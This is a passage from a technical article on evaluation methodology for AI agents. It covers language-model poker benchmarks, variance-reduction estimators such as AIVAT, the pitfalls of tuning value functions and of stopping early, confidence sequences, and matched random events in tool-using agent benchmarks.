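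The model chooses from that list, which sometimes leaves it little to decide. In one hand, GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs, and the first three public cards were a seven, a six and a jack. The code classified this as a strong draw because any eight or three would complete a straight, and it offered only one option, a bet of about a quarter of the pot. GPT-5.5 bet 5 big blinds into a pot of 18.

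Li and colleagues ran at least 5,000 hands for each version between April and May 2026. For comparison, they tested a program that used the same rules without a language model and always chose the first action on the list. They took the score for Claude Opus 4.6 alone from Provost and colleagues.

| Model | Alone | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 4.9 | −5.7 ± 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 8.6 | −8.0 ± 5.7 |
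| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 5.5 | −8.7 ± 12.5 |
| No model, rules only | | −13.2 ± 3.7 |

The table gives scores in BB/100 with 95% margins. Li and colleagues describe their margins as one standard error in the main results but as 95% intervals in an appendix. The table uses the standard-error reading, which matches the scores they took from Provost and colleagues and is more cautious.

PokerSkill reduced the models' losses by 49% to 61%. The improvement is statistically significant for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not for Claude Opus 4.7, whose score with PokerSkill is very uncertain.

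The language models' contribution is less clear. The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and slightly better than any model in the March benchmark. Adding GPT-5.5 to the rules significantly reduced the loss, by a further 7.5 BB/100. The reduction of about 5 BB/100 from adding either Claude model was not significant. Li and colleagues conclude that a model's reasoning adds meaningfully to the rules, but their results clearly support this only for GPT-5.5.

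GPT-5.5 had the best of these scores for a model without outside help, −13.2, and it lost even with PokerSkill. According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, no major language model had beaten the program by June 2026. Newer models have come out since, so the scores from March to May are a poor guide to how the best models of December 2026 would do.

### Correcting with the wrong policy

Li and colleagues also explain AIVAT in an appendix, but the formula they print is not the one Burch and colleagues defined. In words, it is

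score = outcome − Σ [value after the action − value before the action]

where both values assume that the players follow a reference policy close to equilibrium. The sum covers every decision where the evaluator knows these values.

AIVAT corrects a decision only if the evaluator knows the true probability of each possible action. GTO Wizard AI follows the reference policy, so the formula's corrections for its decisions average zero. But the formula does not exclude the decisions of the language model, which does not follow that policy. Correcting those decisions as though it did would subtract the model's mistakes along with its luck.

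The bad bluff from earlier shows the problem. Bluffing is worth −2 big blinds and giving up is worth 0. Suppose the reference policy always gives up here, so the value before the decision is 0. A model that bluffs then scores −2 − (−2 − 0) = 0, and a model that gives up also scores 0 − (0 − 0) = 0.

| How often the agent bluffs | True average | Corrected with its own policy | Corrected with the reference policy |
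|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The last column gives every agent the reference policy's own expected value. In general, if π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, π*(a) is the probability under the reference policy, and V(a) is the estimated value after the action, the correction adds an average error of

Σ [π*(a) − π(a)] · V(a)

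If the values are accurate, this error equals the difference in skill that the evaluator wanted to measure. As in the earlier example where the evaluator was wrong about Ann's policy, the standard error would not reveal the problem.

The mistake in the explanation does not affect PokerSkill's results, because the platform calculated the scores. If the platform had corrected the evaluated agents' decisions in this way, even the worst agents would have scored close to zero, which is GTO Wizard AI's result against itself. Instead, the program that bets its whole stack every time scored −381 BB/100. But an evaluator who built a new platform from the printed formula could end up with a test that hardly distinguishes good agents from bad ones.

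The appendix also gives the platform's variance ratio as about 30, which would make 5,000 hands as informative as 150,000 unadjusted ones. Provost and colleagues claim a ratio of only 10, the same as in Burch and colleagues' tests with a much weaker program. Later data from the platform suggest that both figures are too low for a typical model. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) reports ratios between 24 and 86 for 15 versions of language-model players, with a median of 54. At the median ratio, the margin on GPT-5.4's raw winnings of +29.1 BB/100 would be about ±53, so its apparent win is weak evidence of skill.

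*AV-AIVAT* gives another formula, which corrects for the cards and the evaluated agent's decisions but not for the opponent's decisions, the reverse of what the platform does. This version is unbiased if the evaluator knows the agent's true action probabilities, but it would be hard to apply to a language model.

### What the score measures

A score on this benchmark estimates how much a model would win or lose on average against GTO Wizard AI, given the same instructions and stack sizes. It does not measure poker strength in general.

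Grok 4's and Gemini 3 Pro's results depended heavily on the opponent. In the Game Arena tournament, where language models played each other, Grok 4 won 27.1 BB/100 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 15.2. Against GTO Wizard AI, Grok 4 lost 60.0 and Gemini 3 Pro lost 30.1. The comparison is not exact, because the stacks and instructions differed and models in Game Arena had memory of earlier hands. But aggressive play like Grok 4's could well win a lot from weak opponents and lose a lot to a strong one.

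Because GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, the score also misses some of a model's weaknesses. For instance, Provost and colleagues found that when GTO Wizard AI opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best cards. An observant opponent would learn to fold to those re-raises.

Comparisons between agents that never played each other need similar care. Li and colleagues point out that all three models with PokerSkill lost less to GTO Wizard AI than Slumbot did, but acknowledge that the comparison is indirect. GPT-5.3 without PokerSkill also lost slightly less than Slumbot, at −16.0 against −19.4, but it might still lose to Slumbot, which might exploit different mistakes. Slumbot played GTO Wizard AI in 2022, and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since. The leaderboard has a column for GTO Wizard AI's version, which is worth checking before comparing scores from different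 dates.

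## Fixing the value function and the stopping rule in advance

A luck-adjusted score is unbiased only if the evaluator decides how to calculate it before seeing the results. An evaluator who tunes the value function on the hands it will adjust can reach almost any conclusion. Even with a fixed value function, an evaluator who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will often be wrong.

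### Tuning the values on the test hands

Kim and Sandholm showed how far tuning can go, using the 10,000 published hands from Pluribus's match. They corrected only for the cards, as in their MIVAT test on the same hands. But instead of computing values from a few features, they treated the value of every situation in the calculation as a separate number that they could choose freely. Each hand's score is then

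score(z) = b(z) + Σ c(z, h) · V(h)

where b(z) is the result before any correction, and c(z, h) is the amount that the value V(h) counts towards the score of hand z.

They first adjusted these numbers step by step to minimise the variance of the scores. After 250 steps, all 14 players appeared to be winning more than 200 BB/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are the other players' losses. Pluribus's apparent win rate was 206.2 ± 4.9 BB/100, about 40 times what a strong professional hopes to win. White and Bowling also fitted MIVAT to minimise variance, but they tested it on separate hands.

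Kim and Sandholm then tuned the test statistic, which is the average score divided by its standard error. For every player, they found one set of values that "proved" the player was winning and another that "proved" the player was losing. Pluribus's average was 93 standard errors above zero with one set and 95 below zero with the other. The least extreme of the 28 results was almost 20 standard errors from zero.

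The proof that corrections average zero assumes that the values stay the same whichever card comes, so it does not cover values chosen after the cards are known. Suppose Ann loses 50 big blinds on a hand where the fifth public card is the four of clubs, and the evaluator wants her score to be +200. If no other hand in the sample reached this situation, the evaluator can set the value after the four of clubs to −255.8 and the value after each of the other 43 possible cards to zero. The average value before the card is then −255.8/44 = −5.8, so the correction is −5.8 + 255.8 = +250, which raises Ann's score from −50 to +200.

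The evaluator chose these values because the four of clubs had come, and would have chosen different values after any other card. If the evaluator had chosen them before the deal, another card would have come 43 times out of 44 and lowered Ann's score by 5.8, and the corrections would have averaged zero.

Two hands of no-limit hold'em rarely reach exactly the same situation, so the evaluator can do this to almost every hand. The scores then cluster around one number, which makes the standard error very small. That number is meaningless, because the variance would be just as small if the scores clustered around any other number.

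Kim and Sandholm don't know of any published evaluation that tuned its values this way, and they accept the original Pluribus result. They advise fixing the value function before seeing the evaluation data. An evaluator with no other data can divide the hands into ten parts and score each part with values fitted to the other nine, as Kim and Sandholm did in a further experiment. The corrections still average zero because no hand affects the values used to score it.

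### Giving uncertain hands less weight

In that experiment, Kim and Sandholm tried to reduce the noise by taking into account how reliable each value is. They used Gaussian process regression, a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of each value as well as the value itself. From this they calculated the uncertainty of each hand's score, and gave the more certain scores more weight:

weighted average = Σ wₜ · scoreₜ / Σ wₜ, where wₜ = 1 / Var(scoreₜ)

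If the scores are independent and the variances are right, no other weighted average has a lower variance. The weighting reduced the standard error by about a quarter, so an evaluator would need 43.0% fewer hands for the same precision.

That figure compares the weighted average with an equal-weight average of the same values. Kim and Sandholm fitted those values to only 1,000 hands at a time to save computation, so the values were poor, and the equal-weight average had a wider margin than the raw winnings. Compared with the raw winnings, the weighted average reduces the number of hands needed by only about 27%. The table gives Pluribus's win rate in BB/100, with 95% margins.

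| Value function | Weights | Win rate | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw winnings) | Equal | −7.0 ± 17.2 | |
| Gaussian process | Equal | −2.5 ± 19.4 | |
| Gaussian process | By uncertainty | −2.2 ± 14.7 | 0.3 |
| Bayesian ridge regression | Equal | −8.0 ± 16.3 | |
| Bayesian ridge regression | By uncertainty | 0.0 ± 14.5 | 8.0 |

Weighting can also introduce bias. Suppose a player wins 1 big blind in each of the 90% of hands with small pots and loses 20 in each of the rest. The player's average is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 big blinds per hand. If the values are less certain in big pots, so that those hands get a tenth of the weight, the weighted average is (0.9 × 1 − 0.01 × 20)/0.91 = +0.77, and a losing player appears to be winning. In a large sample the bias is approximately

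Cov(w, score) / E[w]

which is zero only if the weights are uncorrelated with the scores.

Kim and Sandholm argue that their models should avoid this bias because the estimated uncertainty depends only on the description of the hand, not its result. But the description includes the size of the pot, and a player may well do worse in big pots than in small ones. With Bayesian ridge regression, a simpler model, the estimated bias was 8.0 BB/100, while weighting narrowed the margin by less than 2. A player can also benefit from the bias without trying to, though Kim and Sandholm are probably right that players could hardly exploit it on purpose, since they would have to predict where the evaluator's model is uncertain.

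### Checking the results too often

Evaluators have good reason to want to stop early, because they rarely know beforehand how many hands will be enough. The professionals who played Libratus had to complete all 20 scheduled days, no matter how early the result became clear.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. If an evaluator recalculates the interval after every hand and stops once it excludes zero, there are thousands of chances for a miss, so the overall chance of one is higher than 5%.

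Companies have the same problem when they test two versions of a web page. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) simulated 10,000 tests in which the two versions were equally good. With repeated checks, the share of tests that found a difference approached 100%. The ordinary confidence interval narrows in proportion to 1/√n, but in a long enough test, the average will at some point differ from the true value by more than any fixed multiple of 1/√n.

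Luck adjustment does not prevent false results from repeated checking. In the paper that introduced AV-AIVAT, Li and colleagues took 71,439 AIVAT scores from language-model agents that had played GTO Wizard AI. They shifted the scores so that each agent's average was zero, then drew 2,000 simulated matches of 5,000 hands from them. Checking the ordinary confidence interval after every hand from the 30th onwards produced a false winner or loser in 61% of the matches, and half of these false results came within the first 59 hands. When matches were limited to 1,000 hands, 51% still gave false results.

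### Confidence sequences

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of hands in advance and calculate the interval once. An evaluator who wants to stop early can use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one after each hand, with a single guarantee for the whole series:

- **Ordinary interval:** for any one n chosen in advance, the interval after n hands has a 95% chance of containing the true value.
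- **Confidence sequence:** there is a 95% chance that the intervals after every n all contain the true value.

If all the intervals contain the true value, so does the one at which the evaluator stops, whatever the reason for stopping.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas explain how to construct one by imagining a gambler in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (2020). Suppose an agent wins or loses each game, and the evaluator wants to know whether it could be winning only half of them. The gambler starts with $1 and bets on the agent every time. Each win multiplies the gambler's money by 1.5, and each loss multiplies it by 0.5. If the agent wins half its games, the bet is fair, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1.

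In a fair game, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would have more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, but the average in a fair game cannot exceed the starting amount. After eight wins in a row the gambler has 1.5⁸ = $25.63, so the evaluator can rule out a 50% win rate. This holds even if the evaluator checks after every game, because the 5% limit covers reaching $20 at any time.

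To get an interval, the evaluator imagines a separate gambler for each possible average m. A result of X multiplies that gambler's money by

1 + λ(X − m)

where λ is the size of the bet. The interval contains every m against which the gambler has not yet won enough. Since the true average could be above or below m, the evaluator needs bets in both directions, and raises the threshold from $20 to $40 to keep the total chance of error at 5%. The gambler may change λ after each result, but has to choose it before seeing the next one.

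Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also derive an interval from similar bets that an evaluator can calculate with a formula. For scores between −B and B, its half-width after t hands is

2B · [log(2/α) + a term that grows with the observed variance] / Σ λ

where log is the natural logarithm, α is the allowed chance of error, and the sum adds up the bets on all t hands. This interval is exact, meaning that its guarantee holds for any number of hands, but the evaluator has to know in advance that no score can fall outside −B to B.

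Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, offer an alternative that needs no such limit. Its half-width is

s · √[ 2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) · log(√(tρ² + 1)/α) ]

where s is the standard deviation of the scores so far. The constant ρ, which the evaluator fixes in advance, determines the sample size at which the interval is narrowest compared with others of its kind. This interval is asymptotic, so it approaches an exact confidence sequence as the number of hands grows, but may be too narrow early on. With Li and colleagues' settings, it is about 1.6 times as wide as an ordinary 95% interval after 5,000 hands. The evaluator would therefore need more than twice as many hands for the same width, in return for being free to stop at any time.

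### AV-AIVAT: learning from past hands only

AV-AIVAT combines AIVAT's corrections with a confidence sequence. It also lets the evaluator improve the value function during the match, which helps if there were few data to fit it beforehand. The score for hand t is

scoreₜ = vₜ + Σ Sₜ(h) · [Σₐ p(a | h) · Vₜ(h, a) − Vₜ(h, a*)]

The outer sum runs over the points in the hand where a chance event occurs or the evaluated agent acts, and a* is the event or action that occurred there. Sₜ(h) is 1 if the evaluator applies the correction at that point and 0 if not.

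The value function for hand t, Vₜ, may use hands 1 to t − 1, but not hand t. Once those earlier hands are over, Vₜ is fixed, so the original proof that corrections average zero applies to hand t. The evaluator can then use hand t to improve the values for hand t + 1, but must not rescore earlier hands with the new values.

The probabilities p(a | h) must be the true probabilities given everything that has happened so far, including earlier hands and whatever the evaluator has recorded of the agent's internal state. For instance, if that record already shows which action the agent's random number generator has picked, the action is no longer random and the evaluator cannot correct for it using the original probabilities.

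Before seeing the card or action, the evaluator must also decide whether to apply a correction. Suppose a good card and a bad card are equally likely, and the corrections are −2 and +2. An evaluator who corrects only after bad cards adds an average of 1 to the score, even though each correction is calculated properly.

Li and colleagues tested learning during the match only in Leduc hold'em. They simulated 100 matches of 8,192 hands and scored each match in four ways. The fixed values assumed that the opponent chose its actions uniformly at random. Li and colleagues started the learned values from the same assumption and updated them at intervals using the opponent's past actions. The ideal values used the opponent's true policy.

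| Scoring | Standard deviation, chips | Median hands to reach ±0.2 chips | Median hands to reach ±0.1 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winnings | 3.97 | 3,760 | More than 8,192 |
| AIVAT, fixed values | 1.80 | 754 | 3,078 |
| AIVAT, learned values | 1.49 | 649 | 2,280 |
| AIVAT, ideal values | 1.40 | 473 | 1,786 |

Learning reduced the number of hands needed for a precision of ±0.1 chips by 26%. It will probably help less in larger games, because the values improve slowly in situations that the players rarely reach.

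Both kinds of confidence sequence in AV-AIVAT assume a fixed agent and a fixed opponent, so that the expected outcome is the same for every hand. A language model that remembers earlier hands and adapts to its opponent does not meet this condition.

### How many hands AV-AIVAT saves

For no-limit hold'em, Li and colleagues used 15 configurations of PokerSkill's language-model agents, each with 4,028 to 5,000 hands. The GTO Wizard platform had already calculated the AIVAT scores, so this test covers the stopping method but not AV-AIVAT's own correction formula. They shuffled each agent's hands 200 times and recorded how soon the interval narrowed to ±1 big blind per hand.

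| | Median of 15 configurations | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio | 54 | 24 to 86 |
| Reduction in hands, asymptotic interval | 74 times | 55 to 98 times |
| Reduction in hands, exact-type interval | 1.37 times | 1.24 to 1.56 times |

The last row covers only 14 configurations, because the raw winnings of the other usually failed to reach the target.

The two intervals give such different results because the exact-type interval has a minimum width that does not depend on the noise. Li and colleagues limit each bet λ to at most ½, so after t hands the bets add up to at most t/2. Even if the term for the observed variance were zero, the half-width would be at least

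2B · log(2/α) / (t/2) = 4B · log(2/α) / t

In these matches, each player started every hand with 200 big blinds, and Li and colleagues set B to 200. With α = 0.05, the minimum half-width is 2,951/t, so no evaluator can reach ±1 big blind in fewer than 2,952 hands, even if every score is identical. The raw winnings needed only about a third more hands than the AIVAT scores, so luck adjustment could save little.

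A target of ±1 big blind per hand, or ±100 BB/100, is also very coarse, since a player who folds every hand loses less than that. The ±5 BB/100 target used in earlier examples requires a minimum of about 59,000 hands.

The exact-type interval does not carry its 95% guarantee for these AIVAT scores, because the corrections could push a score beyond 200 big blinds, the most a player can win or lose in a hand. The largest AIVAT score in the data was 154 big blinds, but that does not rule out a larger one. Li and colleagues therefore present the result only as a description of how the interval behaved on these hands.

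In Leduc, the score provably stays within 117 chips of zero. Neither the outcome nor any value can exceed 13 chips in either direction. Most changes in value cancel, leaving at most four opponent decisions that can each change the score by up to 26 chips, so the limit is 13 + 4 × 26 = 117. With this limit, the exact interval contained the true value throughout all 400 simulated matches of 4,000 hands, but its half-width at the end of a match was 0.435 chips, about ten times that of an ordinary interval.

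### When the asymptotic interval is too narrow

The asymptotic interval allows a match to stop much sooner, but its error rate was about twice the nominal 5%. In the 2,000 simulated matches without a true winner, it wrongly excluded zero in 10.4%, compared with 61% for the ordinary interval.

Li and colleagues also tested the asymptotic interval on each agent's hands separately. With AIVAT scores, it wrongly excluded zero in an average of 12.4% of matches. Their combined figure for AIVAT scores and raw winnings was 7.1%, which implies an error rate of about 1.8% for raw winnings. The interval was therefore less reliable after luck adjustment.

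The likely reason is that most AIVAT scores are small but a few are very large. With AIVAT scores, the interval typically reached ±0.5 big blinds after 56 or 57 hands, so by the formula the standard deviation up to that point was about 0.75 big blinds. Over a typical full run it must have been at least 1.4, given the noise in the raw winnings and how much AIVAT reduced their variance. The evaluator therefore tends to stop before enough large scores have appeared, while the interval is still too narrow.

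This also makes the 74-fold saving doubtful. The formula allows the evaluator to stop at ±1 big blind after 30 hands, the minimum, if the standard deviation so far is below 0.86. The typical match scored with AIVAT probably stopped there, which would mean that raw winnings took about 2,200 hands. If the formula had used the standard deviation of the full run, AIVAT would have needed roughly 85 hands, a 26-fold saving.

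An evaluator can reduce the errors by testing the settings on other data first. In Leduc, Li and colleagues compared 18 combinations of settings on 400 simulated matches, chose one and tested it on 400 new matches. The error rates were between 1.25% and 2%. No-limit hold'em has much larger pots, so it would need its own test, and the first look would probably have to come later than the 30th hand.

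Despite these problems, the asymptotic interval can detect real differences. When Li and colleagues added 10 BB/100 to every score in the simulated matches, the interval excluded zero within 5,000 hands in 81% of matches, and half of these detections came within about 960 hands. When they added 20 BB/100, the interval excluded zero in every match, typically after 173 hands.

### Stopping early on benchmarks

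The exact interval is more practical for benchmarks where each task is passed or failed, because scores of 0 and 1 have a narrow known range. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) applies confidence sequences to a new model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions. The method predicts from earlier models' results which questions the new model will answer correctly, and uses those predictions to choose the most informative questions. If the predictions are poor, the interval shrinks more slowly but remains valid. On some of the paper's synthetic datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better than the more elaborate rules.

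*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to programs that improve themselves by testing edited versions and keeping at most one in each round. Before each round, the method uses past results to predict how much better or worse each new version will do on each task. It then draws a random order for the tasks and bets only on the difference between the actual results and the predictions. The predictions act as a control variate because their average over all the tasks is known.

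In six recorded series of rounds where a language model rewrote its own instructions, this method needed 19.4% of the possible test results on average and made no wrong decisions. A method that assumed only that each missing result was 0 or 1 needed 39.9%.

### What an evaluator should publish

A reader who sees only a final score and its margin cannot tell whether the evaluator tuned the values or stopped at a convenient moment. Li and colleagues recommend publishing enough for someone else to recalculate the interval without playing any new hands:

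- **The scores.** Every adjusted score up to the stopping point, in order, with missing or invalid hands marked and the raw outcomes included if possible.
- **The corrections.** The method, the action probabilities, and the value function or its training procedure. If the values changed during the match, the record should show when, and that each version came before the hands it scored.
- **The interval.** The type of confidence sequence, its error rate and all its settings. For an exact interval, this includes the limit B and the reason no score can exceed it.
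- **The stopping rule.** The target, the first hand at which the evaluator could stop, the hand at which it did, and whether the match ended before reaching the target.
- **The history of the analysis.** The code version and random seeds, which analyses the evaluator planned in advance, and any later changes.

Li and colleagues tried such a check on the 1,227 false results from their simulation. They recalculated the asymptotic interval at the hand where each evaluator had stopped, and it contained zero in all but one case. But a failed check does not show that the agents are equal. When the true difference was 10 BB/100, the recalculated interval confirmed only 1.4% of the early claims, because the evaluators had usually stopped too soon for a valid interval to exclude zero.

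Their own study shows why the history matters. They had planned to use a limit of 13 chips for the Leduc scores but raised it to 22 after seeing in the data that adjusted scores exceeded 13. They disclosed the change, labelled that result as descriptive and repeated the experiment with the proven limit of 117.

Recalculating an interval does not test whether the adjusted scores are right. Kim and Sandholm's tuned scores would pass that check because the arithmetic was correct. To rule out tuning, an evaluator could publish the value function before the match, or a cryptographic fingerprint of it if the function must stay secret until afterwards. If the values will change during the match, the evaluator could instead publish the learning procedure and its update schedule.

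## Giving tool-using agents the same chance events

A tool-using agent is a language model connected to software it can operate, such as a database, a web browser or a code editor. The model receives a task and writes a reply, which may include a tool call, such as a request to look up an order. Ordinary software carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next reply. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or reaches a limit on steps or time. A grader then scores the outcome.

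An agent's run has more sources of chance than a poker hand. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of an evaluation that can make two runs of the same agent differ, and the table below adapts that list.

| Source of chance | Example | Can the evaluator hold it fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | A benchmark happens to contain many tasks that suit one agent | Yes, by giving every agent the same tasks |
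| Tools and data | A call times out, or a search returns different results the next day | Only in an environment the evaluator controls |
| Simulated user | A language model playing a customer leaves out a detail | Partly |
| The agent's own model | The model happens to start with a different approach | Rarely |
| Grader | A language model fails a run that it passed on an earlier reading | Yes, if the grader is a fixed program |

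### How much runs differ

The largest measurement comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems where automated tests check the agent's fix. They tested every combination of three models, two programs for connecting a model to its tools, and two settings of the model's randomness. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 runs.

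For each version, the best of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points above the worst. A typical standard deviation was about 1.5 points. If two agents are each scored once with that much noise, the 95% margin on the difference between their scores is ±4.2 points, so a reported improvement of 2 or 3 points could easily be luck.

Setting the model's randomness ("temperature") to zero did not help. The model should then always pick the most probable next word, but servers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware and on which requests they process together. When two words are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks. At temperature zero, one version's scores still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of their text. Each run then continues from different text,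 so the differences grow.

An average over 500 problems also doesn't show how much the results on each problem vary between attempts. One agent solved 34.4% of the problems in an average run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five.

An agent's score on a single task can vary even more between attempts when the task is long. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents operate real business software through a browser, in tasks that usually take more than 100 steps. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0, 0.214 and 0.679 out of 1 in three attempts at a workflow for handling a staff grievance. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 on an expenses task.

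Before every run, Shi and colleagues restored the software to an identical starting state, with the same versions and data. They conclude that the environment did not cause these differences. The reset does not control everything, such as page load speed, but small delays are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.679. More likely, an early choice, such as which application to open first, changes the steps that follow. An agent that spends 50 steps on an unfamiliar form may not have enough left to recover. However, these tasks were picked to show large swings, and Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 on the expenses task all three times.

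The grader also adds noise. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 258 tasks that involve images, with one language model playing the user and another grading the runs. They repeated the whole evaluation three times for two agents, and separately had the grader score the same finished runs three times. The table gives the standard deviation of the success rate, in percentage points.

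| | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Three complete reruns | 1.21 | 0.70 |
| Three gradings of the same runs | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Taken at face value, the grader accounts for over 60% of the variance for GPT-5.4 and more than 100% for Kimi K2.6. The second figure is impossible, because a complete rerun includes a new grading. Three values are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, and the true one could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. The grader's noise is probably not negligible here, but its share of the variance is unknown.

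In some evaluations, the environment contributes almost none of the variation in scores. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They ran six pairings of an agent program with a model 52 times each, with the same data, instructions, computing budget and type of machine. They scored each improved program by how often it ranked a delayed flight above a punctual one. The standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095 on average. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

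Retraining a finished program from scratch changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all the noise came from the language models and the servers running them. Giving the agents identical tool results would not have removed that noise.

### From the same tasks to the same events

Most benchmarks already use the simplest form of duplicate play, since every agent gets the same tasks. Suppose an evaluator draws n tasks at random and runs an agent T times on each. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of the agent's average score as

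Var(average) = B/n + W/(nT)

where B is the variance between tasks, because some are harder than others, and W is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term. With 400 runs to spend and B five times as large as W, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

The same paper gives a simpler formula for the standard error that treats all runs as independent. With 100 tasks and four runs each, this formula gives about half the correct value, because runs on the same task tend to have similar results.

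When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the task variance cancels. The amount that can cancel depends on the share B/(B + W). Mustahsan and colleagues estimated this share by running agents 64 times per question on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning. On the hardest questions, it was 30% for GPT-4o and 63% for GPT-5, both with web search, so most of the noise for GPT-4o would remain even after matching the tasks.

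An evaluator who controls the environment can go further and match the chance events within each task. If the order database fails on the first request from one agent, it also fails on the first request from the other. People who work with simulations call this method common random numbers. For two results X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2Cov(X, Y)

The covariance is zero if the runs are independent, and positive if the same events tend to help or hurt both agents. The same failure hurts both agents, so the luck cancels when the evaluator subtracts one result from the other. In mirrored poker hands, it cancels when the evaluator averages the two plays.

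### An unreliable tool

Suppose a task depends on a tool that works with probability 0.8. An agent completes the task with probability 0.9 if the tool works and 0.4 if it doesn't. Its expected value is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8

Each run counts as 0 or 1, so its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If agents A and B both have these probabilities and the tool works or fails independently for each, the variance of the difference between their scores is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32.

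If both agents get the same tool state, their results are correlated. A working tool raises each agent's chance of success by 0.5, so the covariance is

Cov(X, Y) = 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.04

and the variance of the difference falls to 0.32 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.24. The agents still make their own random choices, which account for everything that is left.

| | Separate tool states | Same tool state |
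|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 64% | 68% |
| Only A succeeds | 16% | 12% |
| Only B succeeds | 16% | 12% |
| Both fail | 4% | 8% |
| Variance of the difference | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Each agent succeeds 80% of the time in both columns, so sharing the tool state does not bias the comparison. To estimate the difference to within ±5 percentage points at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 492 pairs of runs with separate tool states, or 369 with a shared state. As with mirrored poker hands, the evaluator has to treat each pair as one observation when calculating the standard error.

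The table also shows why counts of wins and losses can mislead. Suppose B is a new version of A, and a report lists the tasks that A completed and B did not. B appears to have got worse on 16% of tasks in one design and 12% in the other, although it is as good as A on every task. In *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, Zhang (2026) points out that such counts in evaluations of new tools and skills depend on how the evaluator matched the runs, and do not give the share of tasks where the agent's expected result fell.

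Sharing helps less if the agents respond differently to the tool. In general, the covariance is 0.16 times the effect of a working tool on A times its effect on B. In the next table, A is the same as before and only B changes.

| B's chance of success if the tool works / fails | Variance, separate states | Variance, same state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 / 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
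| 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 / 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

In the second row, B copes well with failures, so sharing the tool state saves only 11%. In the third, B never uses the tool, so sharing makes no difference. In the last, B does better without the tool, perhaps because the tool's long results confuse it. Good luck for A is then bad luck for B, so sharing makes the comparison noisier.

### Why one shared seed is not enough

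The obvious way to give two agents the same chance events is to start the simulator with the same seed. The simulator takes its random numbers in order from a fixed sequence, and the seed determines the starting point.

Suppose a call fails if its number is below 0.2, and the sequence begins 0.91, 0.15, 0.70. Agent A searches the help pages, checks a calendar and then queries the database. Agent B skips the calendar.

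| Number | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | Help pages: works | Help pages: works |
| 0.15 | Calendar: fails | Database: fails |
| 0.70 | Database: works | |

The database works for A and fails for B, even though they had the same seed. From the calendar call onwards, each random number determines a different event for A than for B.

*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes the same problem in epidemic simulations. Suppose a simulator goes through a list of people, draws a random number to determine whether each one gets infected, and draws an incubation period for those who do. If a vaccine protects the first person, the simulator skips that person's incubation period, so the second person gets a different random number than in the run without the vaccine. The vaccine can then appear to infect or protect someone who has no contact with the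 person who received it. Averages over many runs are still correct, but the shared seed no longer reliably reduces noise, because the covariance between the paired runs may shrink to zero or become negative.

Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the identity of the event instead of taking the next one in a sequence. For an agent's tool calls, this would be

random number = g(seed, tool, resource, repeat number)

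The function g always returns the same number for the same inputs, and its numbers for different inputs behave as if they were independent. The first query about order 17 gets the same number whether an agent makes it at the start of the run or after 30 other calls. If an agent never checks the calendar, the calendar's number goes unused and the other numbers stay the same.

An older, partial remedy is to give each tool its own sequence of random numbers. An extra calendar call then doesn't affect the database. But if one agent looks up an extra order, all of its later database queries still get the wrong numbers.

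### Deciding which events are the same

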